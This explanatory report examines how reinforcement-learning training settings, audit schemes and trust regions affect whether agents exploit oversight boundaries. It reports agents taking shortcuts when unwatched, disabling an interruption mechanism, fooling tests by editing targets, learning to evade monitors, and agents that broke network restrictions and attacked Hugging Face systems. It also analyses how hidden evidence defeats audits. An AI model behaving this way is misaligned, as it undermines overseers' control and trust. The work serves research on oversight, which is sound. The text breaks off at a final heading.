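# How optimizer stability affects whether reinforcement learning agents exploit oversight boundaries

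## What are oversight boundaries, and which parts of training might matter?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for its actions. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Researchers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

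People who deploy reinforcement learning agents often set an oversight boundary, a line in the agent's behaviour beyond which a penalty starts or a human looks at what happened. For example, an agent that issues refunds might need approval for anything above $500. Agents in training do not always react to these boundaries as their designers hoped. The reward is one possible cause, because it defines what training aims for, but training also depends on the size of each update, how the algorithm estimates which actions helped, how much randomness the agent keeps, and what it could already do at the start. These settings might affect how close an agent comes to a boundary, and whether it crosses, even when the reward stays the same. Few experiments test this directly, and much of the evidence comes from related problems.

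### Policy, return and advantage

An agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the policy as a function that assigns a probability to every action in every state, a state being a situation the agent can be in. In current systems the function is usually a neural network. The rewards from one attempt at the task add up to the return. Chance enters through both the policy and the environment, so training aims at the average, or expected return:

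J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, τ for one whole attempt and R(τ) for its return. J is the objective, the quantity that training maximizes, though designers may add other terms to it. The optimizer, in the broad sense, is everything that determines how training changes the policy to increase the objective.

The basic move is a small step uphill, θ_new = θ_old + α∇J(θ_old), where α is the step size and ∇J, the policy gradient, is the direction in which J rises fastest. Computing ∇J looks impossible at first, because the return depends on an environment that nobody can differentiate. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course, derives the way round. The probability of an attempt is a long product, in which some factors belong to the environment and others to the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do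 not depend on θ, so they vanish. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Φₜ ]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Φ is a weight for how well things went. In practice the algorithm lets the agent try things, then raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its weight.

The weight can be the whole return, only the rewards that came after the action, or those later rewards minus a baseline that depends only on the state. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇log π is zero. The most common weight is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the policy's average return from that state, so the advantage measures how much better the action did than usual. All these weights give the same gradient on average,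 but they differ in variance, which is how much the estimate varies from one batch of attempts to the next.

### Cliffs, thresholds and ways to exploit them

A penalty cliff is a point at which a small change in behaviour causes a sudden large loss. Professional Paraplanner's *Frozen childcare threshold catches more families* describes one that affects parents of young children in England. A household loses its funded childcare once either parent's adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. The IFS, a British research institute for public finance, points out that the household loses the entire value of the support at once. A small pay rise can therefore leave a family thousands of pounds worse off.

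A review threshold is a set amount, and inspectors look only at activity above it. For example, American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a pamphlet from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, stresses that handling large sums of cash is legal. The government sees a $10,001 transaction but doesn't penalize the customer for it.

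In this field, an agent exploits something when it earns the reward used in training (the proxy reward) without delivering what the designers wanted (the true reward). OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, in which an agent trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% higher than human players without ever finishing the course. DeepMind (2020) observed that the points for targets had changed the optimal policy, so a better algorithm would only have made the agent circle more reliably.

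An agent can exploit a boundary by crossing it where nobody will notice. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this, in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal. The short route passes over a tile that deducts 30 points when a supervisor is present and nothing when the supervisor is away. The supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see when. According to the figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), reaching the goal adds 50 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route therefore scores 47 when the supervisor is away, but its true value is 17 because the 30-point penalty should still count. The long route scores 41 whether or not the supervisor is present.

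Another way is to stay just below the line. FinCEN gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. US law calls this structuring and makes it a crime when the purpose is to avoid the report. Staying below the line counts as an exploit only if the designers wanted something that the line fails to capture, so closeness to the line isn't enough to prove one. A driver doing 69 where the limit is 70, for example, is obeying the law.

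An agent can also give up the whole task because of the boundary. The CBI (2026), a British employers' group, said that parents near the childcare cliff cut their hours or turn down promotions, and that some mothers stop working altogether. Similarly, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when the reward is lopsided, language models learn to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests. These models stay within the boundary but aren't very useful.

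### A running example

A very small problem makes the mechanics visible. An agent chooses an amount x between 0 and 100 and earns x. If x exceeds 50, it loses 100. Its policy is a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, from which it draws x afresh each time. As long as the curve stays well inside the range, the expected reward is

J = μ − 100 · P(x > 50)

If σ stays at 5, the numbers come out as follows.

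| Mean μ | Chance of crossing 50 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003% | 30.0 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 37.7 |
| 45 | 15.9% | 29.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |

The best mean is about 39.8. An agent without randomness could choose exactly 50 and earn 50, but this agent's draws vary, so it does best with a lower mean. Even then, about one draw in fifty crosses the boundary.

Suppose the policy gradient takes one step at μ = 40. For a bell curve, the derivative of log π with respect to μ is (x − μ)/σ². A draw of 43 gets a reward 5.3 above the average of 37.7, so it adds 0.12 × 5.3, or about 0.6, to the gradient and pushes μ up. A draw of 51 gets a reward of −49, which is 86.7 below average, so it subtracts about 38 and pushes μ down. One crossing therefore cancels about sixty draws like the first. Yet a batch of 32 draws has a 48% chance of containing no crossing, and such a batch will almost always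 move the mean up towards the line, although the true gradient at 40 points very slightly down. Variance in the gradient estimate could therefore matter where the reward drops sharply.

The same example can model a review threshold. Suppose an inspector reviews every x above 50 but catches the agent only with probability q. Choosing 100 then earns 100 − 100q on average. If q is below one half, that is more than the agent earns by choosing 50.

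### Divergence and entropy

Two quantities recur in the methods that hold a policy steady. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, writes it as

KL(P ‖ Q) = E over x drawn from P of [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

Suppose a policy stops at the line 90% of the time and crosses it 10% of the time, while an older policy did each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the order matters. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). Moving the mean from 30 to 40 with σ = 5 gives a divergence of 2.

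Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how random a single policy is. The half-and-half policy has an entropy of 0.69, and the 90/10 policy has 0.33. For a bell curve, entropy depends only on the spread σ, falling from 3.03 at σ = 5 to 1.42 at σ = 1.

### Tools that change the objective and tools that change the path

A KL penalty subtracts β · KL(current ‖ reference) from the objective, where the reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning and the weight β sets how strongly drift from it is penalised. This changes which policy is best. In the running example, with the reference mean at 30 and β = 5, the best mean moves from 39.8 down to about 34.6. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy H to the objective and also changes the optimum. If the agent can adjust σ, the plain objective favours shrinking σ towards zero and moving the mean up against the line,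 while the bonus rewards staying somewhat random.

Other tools do not change the optimum. A trust region limits how far one update can move the policy from the policy just before it. It is easy to confuse with a KL penalty because both may use the same divergence, but a trust region moves with the policy. An agent that starts at μ = 10 and can move by at most 1 per update needs thirty updates to get near 39.8, but the trust region does not prevent it from getting there. Step sizes and advantage estimators also leave the optimum unchanged, provided the estimator keeps the right gradient on average. Estimators that rescale rewards within each batch may not meet this condition. Starting from a policy already trained by imitation (a warm start) does not change the optimum either.

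The path training takes can still lead to a bad outcome, even with the same reward and objective. In the running example at σ = 5, an agent that starts at μ = 80 incurs the penalty on nearly every draw. The penalty then no longer distinguishes one draw from another, and a higher x still earns more, so the gradient points up. With small steps, the agent drifts to the top of the range and stays there, on the wrong side of the line, earning roughly 0 when 37.7 was available. Any start above about 60 ends this way, and a single oversized step from a safe position could have the same result.

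Some common practices belong on both sides of the division. Leike and colleagues gradually lowered the weight of the entropy term over the first 500,000 of a million training steps in several of their grids, so the objective changed during training. Periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one turns a fixed anchor into something closer to a trust region. Lambert describes a controller from early work on language models that raises β by up to 2% per update when the divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below, so the run has no single fixed objective.

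Lambert reports that recent recipes for training tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty for distance from a reference model and instead limit drift from the policy that generated the training data. In one recipe that Lambert worked on, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

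### The question in testable form

To isolate the optimizer's effect on behaviour at the boundary, an experiment would hold the environment and reward constant, vary one training setting, and repeat the run with many random seeds. It would record how far the agent stays from the boundary, how often it crosses, and whether it still does its job. Varying a KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes the objective even though the reward stays fixed, so further tests would be needed to identify the cause of any change in behaviour.

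In 2017, Leike and colleagues found that the choice of learning algorithm affected whether agents evaded oversight in one gridworld but not in another. They trained two algorithms on the same rewards: A2C, which uses the policy gradient, and Rainbow, which learns the value of each action and picks the best. On the absent-supervisor grid, both took the shortcut when unwatched. On the other grid, the agent had to pass a tile that froze it half the time, as if an operator had switched it off, and a button on a detour disabled this mechanism. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. The evidence is thin, since the researchers discarded the worst quarter of their runs to reduce noise, which may have hidden the instability that matters here. Rainbow's result also depended on a small code change that made it learn from the action the environment executed instead of the one it had proposed.

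Theory supports the second result. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that Q-learning, the method underlying Rainbow, does not learn to resist interruption. The explanation at the time was that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction does not predict the behaviour. Several standard criteria for a good policy agree in ordinary problems but differ once a supervisor can override actions. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if no override existed, so the agent has no incentive to avoid one. Methods that search directly for the highest total reward do give the agent that incentive. The choice of algorithm can therefore change behaviour at a boundary even when the reward stays the same.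 Here it does so by changing what training converges to, so the claim that optimizers only affect the path of training is too simple as a general rule.

### A stable run and a safe policy

Engineers call a training run stable when its curves are smooth, its outputs stay coherent and different seeds end in similar places. A run can meet all three criteria even if the agent crosses an oversight boundary every time. OpenAI warns that in policy gradient methods the training loss can fall without limit while performance collapses, and that only the average return is worth watching. But the average return measures the proxy reward, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found settings in which the gains in that reward came disproportionately from answers that exploited it, so the rising curve partly reflected the exploit.

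Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the absent-supervisor grid. Reward rose and mostly stabilized, and the models learned to take the shortcut. They still took it with a finer advantage estimator or a small entropy bonus, and an entropy bonus ten times larger made their outputs incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the shortcut-taking to poor exploration, saying that the models find the shortcut immediately and never try the longer route.

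That can explain only part of the result. The better 7-billion runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10, and the 14-billion run reached about 40 and 25. The gap between observed and true reward is 15 in both cases, which matches stepping on the tile in every unwatched episode (30 points, half the time). An agent that explored perfectly and maximized the stated reward would take the long route when watched and the shortcut when not, averaging 44 observed and 29 true, so its gap would also be 15.

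## Do trained agents gather just below a review threshold?

In the running example, an agent without randomness does best at exactly 50, while one with some randomness keeps a margin from the threshold. Settling at the threshold is therefore not a sign of a faulty optimizer.

Inspectors rarely catch every crossing, though. If they check amounts above 50 with probability p and charge a fine F each time, choosing 100 earns 100 − pF on average. Training maximizes that average, so the ideal agent is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average fine, pF, affects whether it crosses. The average fine is 60 whether the agent faces a 60% chance of a fine of 100, a 6% chance of 1,000, or a 0.6% chance of 10,000. In each case, crossing earns 40 on average and stopping at 50 earns 50, so the agent should stop.

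The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in 1968. Gans and Holden explain in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026) that it implies authorities can inspect rarely if the sanction is large enough. This saves money, because raising a fine costs nothing and each inspection has to be paid for. People can't pay more than they own, which limits how large a fine can usefully be, but a company that trains an AI agent writes the reward itself and can set the fine as high as it likes.

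### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is economists' term for a pile of cases just on the unpunished side of a threshold. It appears when many decisions of different sizes face the same threshold. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, and without review its amounts would spread evenly from 0 to 100, ten for each unit. The agent loses one unit of reward for each unit it lowers an amount, and going above 50 brings an expected penalty of 10. It cuts amounts between 50 and 60 to 50, because this loses less reward than the penalty would. It leaves all other amounts unchanged, accepting the penalty on those above 60. The histogram now has 100 extra cases at 50 and a gap from 50 to 60, but is otherwise unchanged.

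In 2010, Emmanuel Saez looked for clusters of taxpayers at incomes where the tax rate changes, and Henrik Kleven reviewed the method in 2016. Enforcement thresholds can also produce clusters. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) cites several studies in which firms adjusted their revenue or legal form around size limits that bring stricter enforcement.

A sensible tax authority may accept some bunching. In the model that Hämäläinen and colleagues build on, a firm caught hiding tax pays a multiple of the hidden amount. If the multiple is two, auditing half of the suspicious reports removes the gain from lying. An authority that can't afford this for every firm does best to audit only profit reports below a cutoff. Firms with higher profits then all report exactly the cutoff, the lowest figure that escapes an audit.

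To measure how many extra cases fall just below a threshold, a researcher needs to know what the histogram would have looked like without it. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) describes how to do this for bank transactions. Banks review transactions above confidential alert thresholds, and the paper examines whether money launderers had learned the thresholds and were splitting their payments to stay below them.

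The first step is a histogram with the threshold exactly on the edge between two bins. The researcher then marks out a window around the threshold where manipulation could occur, fits a smooth curve (a high-degree polynomial) to the bins outside it, and extends the curve across the window. The extended curve is the estimate of what honest data would look like. Jensen and colleagues add up the excess below the threshold and the shortfall above it:

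ζ = Σ (observed − fitted), over bins just below + Σ (fitted − observed), over bins just above

In the example with 1,000 tasks, the excess is 100 cases and the shortfall is 100, so ζ is 20% of all cases. The last step estimates the uncertainty in this figure by bootstrapping. The researcher repeats the calculation on 10,000 new samples, each drawn at random from the data with replacement.

The method can find small effects if there is enough data. With 250,000 simulated transactions, of which 0.5% were large payments split into smaller ones, the estimate was 1.5%, with a lower confidence limit of 1.29%. With 50,000 transactions and only 0.1% split, the same specification gave a slightly negative estimate and missed the manipulation. On real transactions from Spar Nord, a Danish bank, Jensen and colleagues found no bunching. The distribution of transactions also did not change when the bank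 moved its threshold, which is a useful second check because real bunching should move with the threshold.

Launderers must know a threshold to gather just below it, but an agent in training doesn't need to know it beforehand, because it makes thousands of attempts and receives a reward after each one. If crossing the threshold changes the reward often enough, training can locate it even if no one discloses it.

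### An audit experiment with language models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, applied the bunching estimator to reinforcement learning, and believe they were the first to do so. They trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, small by current standards, to answer general user requests. The reward came from a proxy reward model, a second network trained on preference data to score answers. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the average score from two larger reward models, which they call the gold reward. Because this score also comes from models, they checked it against judge models from another developer, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

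They measure all scores in standard deviations of a common reference set, which makes proxy and gold scores comparable. The proxy score minus the gold score is the answer's rent, a term from economics for income that no real contribution backs. The share of the proxy gain during training that the gold reward does not match is the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

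An index of 0 means all the improvement was real, and 1 means none of it was. Without audits, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on which models served as policy and proxy. Proxy reward kept rising while gold reward levelled off.

The policies' behavior depended heavily on what their proxy rewarded. Policies trained against a proxy built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in response to 97% to 100% of test questions. Those trained against a proxy built on Meta's Llama learned to avoid factual questions, leaving 67% or 98% of them unanswered. Neither proxy could verify facts. The optimizer was the same throughout, so this difference comes from the reward.

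For the audits, Wang and colleagues used one pairing, a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy, and trained for 600 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with eight answers per prompt. The algorithm was RLOO, which sets the advantage of an answer to its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. An unaudited answer received its proxy score, z_p. An audited answer received

R = z_g − F · max(0, ρ − τ)

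where z_g is the gold score, ρ the rent, F the size of the fine and τ a tolerance. They set τ so that about 10% of answers from the model before reinforcement learning would exceed it. An audit therefore does two things. It replaces the proxy score with the gold score, and it fines any rent above the tolerance.

Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2, a gold score of 1 and a tolerance of 0.8, so its rent is 0.2 over the limit. It earns 2 if it is not audited and, with F = 20, 1 − 20 × 0.2 = −3 if it is.

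Random audits checked every answer with the same probability p. Three versions audited 2%, 5% and 20% of answers, with fines F of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the expected fine p × F was 1 in each. In short pilot runs, an expected fine of 0.1 had closed 17% of the gap in rent between no audits and full gold reward, and an expected fine of 1 had closed 44%.

In targeted audits, a second proxy, built on Llama, also scored each answer. An answer went to audit whenever the Qwen proxy's score exceeded the Llama proxy's by more than a fixed review threshold. At the start, this caught 5% of answers, and F was 20. A large disagreement between the proxies suggests that an answer is exploiting a quirk in one of them. A policy that learned the rule could keep the disagreement just under the threshold.

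### The excess below the audit threshold

To test whether answers gather just below the threshold, Wang and colleagues took the disagreement scores of all training answers after step 100, 256,000 per run. They sorted the scores into bins 0.05 wide and fitted a degree-7 polynomial to the bins within 1.0 of the threshold, leaving out a window from 0.25 below the threshold up to the threshold. That window held 3.7% more answers than the fitted curve predicted (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%). They compared this with a run that used random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, and found an excess of 0.1% (−1.1% to 1.3%). The difference was 3.6 percentage points (−0.2 to 7.6).

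That interval includes zero, so the result is only preliminary evidence of bunching. Wang and colleagues describe it similarly. The comparison also came from a single run, so its narrow interval cannot reflect variation between random seeds.

The fitting method is another reason for caution. Jensen and colleagues leave bins on both sides of the threshold out of the fit, because manipulation lowers the counts above it and raises those below. Wang and colleagues left out only the bins below. If audits made answers just above the threshold rarer, those low counts would pull the fitted curve down, and the bins below would seem to hold too many answers even if none had moved there. The policy would still have responded to the threshold, but by avoiding the region above it rather than gathering just below it.

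The effect is small in any case. The 3.7% is a share of the answers expected in the window, so if the window held, say, 5% of all answers, the excess would be fewer than one in every 500 answers overall. Over the same training, the share of answers that triggered a targeted audit rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Policies that had learned to evade the audits on a large scale would have lowered this share.

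The reward structure could explain this rise without a failure of deterrence. An answer with a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 2 has no rent, so it still earns 2 after an audit, and there is no incentive to keep it below the threshold. Only answers with rent lose reward by crossing the threshold, and targeted audits did reduce rent sharply. The capture index fell from 0.41 without audits to 0.05 with them. An agent can therefore collect less rent under this kind of review and still trigger it more often. In the running example, every crossing reduces the reward by the same amount, which gives a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold.

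### Rare fines and frequent fines

The three versions of random audits did not work equally well, although Becker's argument implies that they should deter equally because p × F is the same for all three. The table gives the capture index and the win rate, which is how often the judges preferred the final model's answer to the one from the model before reinforcement learning.

| Audits during training | Share checked | Fine F | Win rate | Capture index |
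|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Random, gold score but no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Random, intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | – | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three random versions with fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 (interval 0.016 to 0.065) for each tenfold increase in audit probability. Rare, severe audits halved the capture index, but the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers to those from training without audits. The policy earned less proxy reward without getting much better at the task.

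Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the training signal. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 with rare, severe audits, −7.5 with frequent, mild ones and −1.3 without audits. Their estimator did not rescale rewards within each group, as some others do. Rescaling would have shrunk these extremes.

Such values could do damage because of how RLOO calculates advantages. Suppose eight answers to one prompt are all like the earlier example, with a proxy score of 2 and a rent slightly over the tolerance, and one of them is audited. With F = 50, the audited answer earns −9, so its advantage is −11. The other seven are just as bad, but each gets an advantage of about +1.6 because the audited answer lowers the average they are compared with. With F = 5, the audited answer earns 0 and its advantage is −2, while the others get only about +0.3. A severe fine therefore penalizes one answer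 heavily and rewards the others for escaping audit by chance.

These errors cancel out over enough audits, but a training run may not contain enough. Each update used 512 answers. At a 2% audit rate about ten of them went to audit, and since roughly one answer in ten exceeded the tolerance at the start, an early update contained about one fine. More than a third of early updates would have contained none at all. At a 20% rate there were about ten fines per update. The running example has the same problem, with an expected fine of 60 in every row:

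| Chance of a check | Fine | Standard deviation of the fine | Chance that 32 crossings bring no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 49 | nearly 0 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 237 | 14% |
| 0.6% | 10,000 | 772 | 82% |

In the last row, most batches of 32 crossings contain no penalties. The agent drifts up during those batches, and then a rare batch with a penalty causes a very large update that moves it back down.

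The experiment doesn't completely isolate this effect, because the schemes have equal expected fines but different expected rewards. Each audit also replaces the proxy score with the gold score, which happens more often when audits are frequent. The earlier answer with a proxy score of 2 earns an average of 1.78 under rare, severe audits, 1.75 under the intermediate scheme and 1.60 under frequent, mild audits. Part of the difference between the schemes therefore comes from their different objectives.

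The run without fines gives some idea of how large that part is. Replacing the score for 5% of answers, with no fine attached, raised the win rate by 0.014. Moving from rare, severe audits to the intermediate version raised it by 0.037. If the two effects simply add up, the extra gold scores account for at most 0.014 of that increase. More than half would then have other causes, and noise in the fines is the natural candidate. This estimate is rough because the win rate varied by 0.019 (one standard deviation) across the three seeds of the intermediate version. A cleaner test would keep the rare, severe audits and change only how the algorithm turns them into updates.

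In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating noise from incentive. They trained language models on programming and arithmetic tasks in which an automatic test could be fooled. In one environment, a model could pass by changing the target number in its own solution file. A reliable check could expose this, but the budget covered only some of the answers that passed.

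They proved that when the algorithm's only adjustment to the reward is subtracting the group average, the expected policy gradient depends only on the audit probability times the change in reward for a caught cheat, the same product as in Becker's model. The proof covers one step from a fixed policy, not a whole training run, partly because common optimizers rescale or clip the gradient, and averaging clipped gradients is not the same as clipping their average.

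In the arithmetic environment, one scheme audited 28% of the passing answers and scaled up the effect of each audit so that the average update matched that of a full audit. This reduced cheating, but in all three seeds the scheme's final accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than that of a scheme that used the same audit budget on selected groups of answers. A full audit finished within about two points of the selective scheme, so the average update does not explain the loss. Li and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the estimate and to which answers were audited. In the programming environment, the two budgeted schemes had similar results, so the effect depends on the task.

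Their results also include a case where the incentive against cheating was too weak. In the programming environment, the reward was 3.5 for a passing answer, 0.5 for an honest failure and −2.5 for a caught cheat. With random checks on 33% of passing answers, a cheat still received about 1.5 on average, three times the reward for an honest failure. After training, 46% to 56% of answers were cheats. This difference in reward can explain the cheating without noise.

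In both experiments, rare or noisy penalties reduced exploitation but also lowered the quality of the work. Li and colleagues did not test for bunching, and Wang and colleagues tested for it only under targeted audits, so it remains unknown whether noisier penalties change how close an agent comes to a review threshold.

### Runs with a different KL weight

All the audit runs used a penalty on KL divergence from the model before reinforcement learning, with weight β = 0.005. Wang and colleagues also trained without audits at other weights to see whether the gold reward would start to fall once the policy could drift further. They measured the drop from the smoothed peak of the gold reward to its final level.

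The drop was at most 0.007 standard deviations at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05, with one seed each, and 0.067 in one exploratory run at β = 0.001. This fits their explanation that the KL penalty kept the gold reward from collapsing in the main runs. But 0.067 is within the range of 0.00 to 0.10 that they report for this drop, which they call deadweight loss, and in their simulations the measure averaged 0.02 even when there was no real loss. One seed per weight is too few to tell whether the penalty made the difference. These runs also had no review threshold, so they are evidence about exploitation of a flawed reward in general, not about behaviour near a threshold.

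### Evading the monitor

So far the chance of a check has been fixed or has followed a fixed rule, but in practice an agent may be able to lower it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing its task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule still yields more reward after the expected penalty, training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to get round. Further training can then make the agent better at avoiding detection. A better monitor helps, but Baum argues that it starts a contest between monitor and agent without changing the incentive. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports the same tendency in experiments, where models that lost reward whenever a monitor flagged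 them still learned both to exploit the reward and to evade the monitor.

Gans and Holden find that rare, severe audits can deter every type of agent only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the sanction can exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no fine is large enough to deter it. Stronger auditing deters some agents but leads those that still break the rules to hide their violations better, so the share of violators that inspectors catch can fall. If an agent can pay to learn whether an audit is coming, the audit rate must stay at or above a certain minimum, however large the fine. Rare audits are the most vulnerable to this problem, and they also add noise to training.

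They apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had to find secret strings by exploiting particular software flaws. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorized means, but the test's published description led them to expect a check on their methods, so they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which could lose them only the credit for the task. If they couldn't solve a task honestly, stopping earned no credit either, so cheating was never worse than stopping.

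These agents reacted to a nonexistent boundary that they had read about, so language models can respond to a review threshold before training has penalized them for crossing it. A bunching test on training rewards would not capture this reaction, because the rewards contained no threshold.

Learning to evade inspectors can change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In the running example with a fine of 100, an agent's best choice is to stop at 50 if inspectors catch it 60% of the time. If it learns in training to hide well enough that they catch it only 40% of the time, its best choice jumps to 100, and a bunching test would then find nothing unusual just below the line.

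## Do trust regions and adaptive penalties keep agents back from a cliff?

When inspectors catch only 40% of crossings, the best choice in the running example is 100, but an agent that learns in small steps may never get there. With σ = 5, the expected reward peaks at about 39.8 when the mean is 42.4, falls until the mean reaches 57.6, and then rises towards a reward of 60. Small steps past 42.4 lower the reward, so only an update large enough to clear the 15-unit-wide dip would take the agent across. A limit on update size could therefore keep an agent on the safe side of a line, or on the wrong side if training started there.

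### A limit on each update

The standard method with such a limit is TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). It collects attempts with the old policy and uses them to predict how a slightly different policy would do:

maximize E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A(s,a) ], subject to average KL(old ‖ new) ≤ δ

The ratio reweights the old policy's data, so an action that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. The surrogate objective uses this reweighted data to predict how well the new policy will perform. The prediction becomes less reliable as the policies diverge, because the new policy will reach situations that the old one rarely reached.

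TRPO's theory guarantees that the true reward rises by at least the surrogate's gain minus C times the largest KL in any state. C is 4γ/(1−γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 it is 39,600 times the largest advantage. A high cliff produces large advantages, so the theory implies smaller steps near one. The practical algorithm instead limits the KL to a chosen δ that doesn't depend on the cliff's height.

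It also limits the average KL over states, because limiting the KL in every state is impractical. Suppose an agent faces an oversight boundary in 1% of its situations and changes its behaviour only there. An average limit of 0.01 then allows a KL of 1 in those situations. If the agent's actions follow a normal distribution, the mean can shift by 1.41 standard deviations, ten times as far as if the change were spread evenly across all situations.

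The running example has only one situation, and by the earlier formula for two bell curves, a limit of δ allows a move of σ√(2δ) per update. The numbers below use δ = 0.01 and the original penalty of 100 for every crossing.

| Spread σ | Largest move per update | Best mean | Updates for the last five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 39.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45.1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 48.5 | 71 |

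The limit slows the approach and leaves the destination unchanged.

That conclusion assumes accurate gradients. With small batches, a trust region can bring an agent closer to a cliff. TRPO approximates the surrogate with a straight line, which is always highest at the edge of the trust region, so an update normally takes the full step in the direction of the batch's gradient estimate. Suppose each batch has eight draws and the algorithm measures advantages from the batch average. Each update then raises the mean unless the batch contains a crossing, in which case it lowers it. At σ = 5 the mean hovers around 43.1, where the two kinds of batch are equally likely, and the agent crosses 8% of the time instead of 2%. With 32 draws per batch, the mean hovers around 39.9. Ordinary gradient ascent with very small steps avoids this problem because a crossing causes a much larger move than a harmless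 draw.

### Why clipping is not a firm limit

PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), replaces the explicit limit with a simpler device. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes

E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) ]

where clip holds r between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, an action with an advantage of 10 contributes at most 12, even if its probability has risen by half. Raising the probability further gains nothing, so that action stops pushing the policy. For an action with a negative advantage, the push stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

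An action's probability can change even when that action contributes nothing to the update, because the same network sets the probabilities of all actions. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that updates driven by other samples can move a ratio further outside the range. They recorded ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the upper bound was 1.2.

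They also proved that the KL can grow without limit even when the sampled action's probability ratio stays within bounds. Suppose an agent stays well back from a line with probability 0.6, stops at it with probability 0.3 and crosses it with probability 0.1, and the batch contains only an instance of staying well back. If the new probabilities are 0.6, 0.001 and 0.399, the ratio for the sampled action is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. But crossing is now about four times as likely, and the KL is about 1.57, over 150 times a limit of 0.01.

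*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the clip as a check on a noisy, single-sample estimate of divergence. Language models also write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so small changes can compound without reaching the clip's bound. If every token's ratio is 1.01, none comes near the bound, but a response of 500 tokens becomes about 145 times as likely. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clips token by token, while training for Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clips at the level of the whole response.

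### Sudden drops in the reward surface

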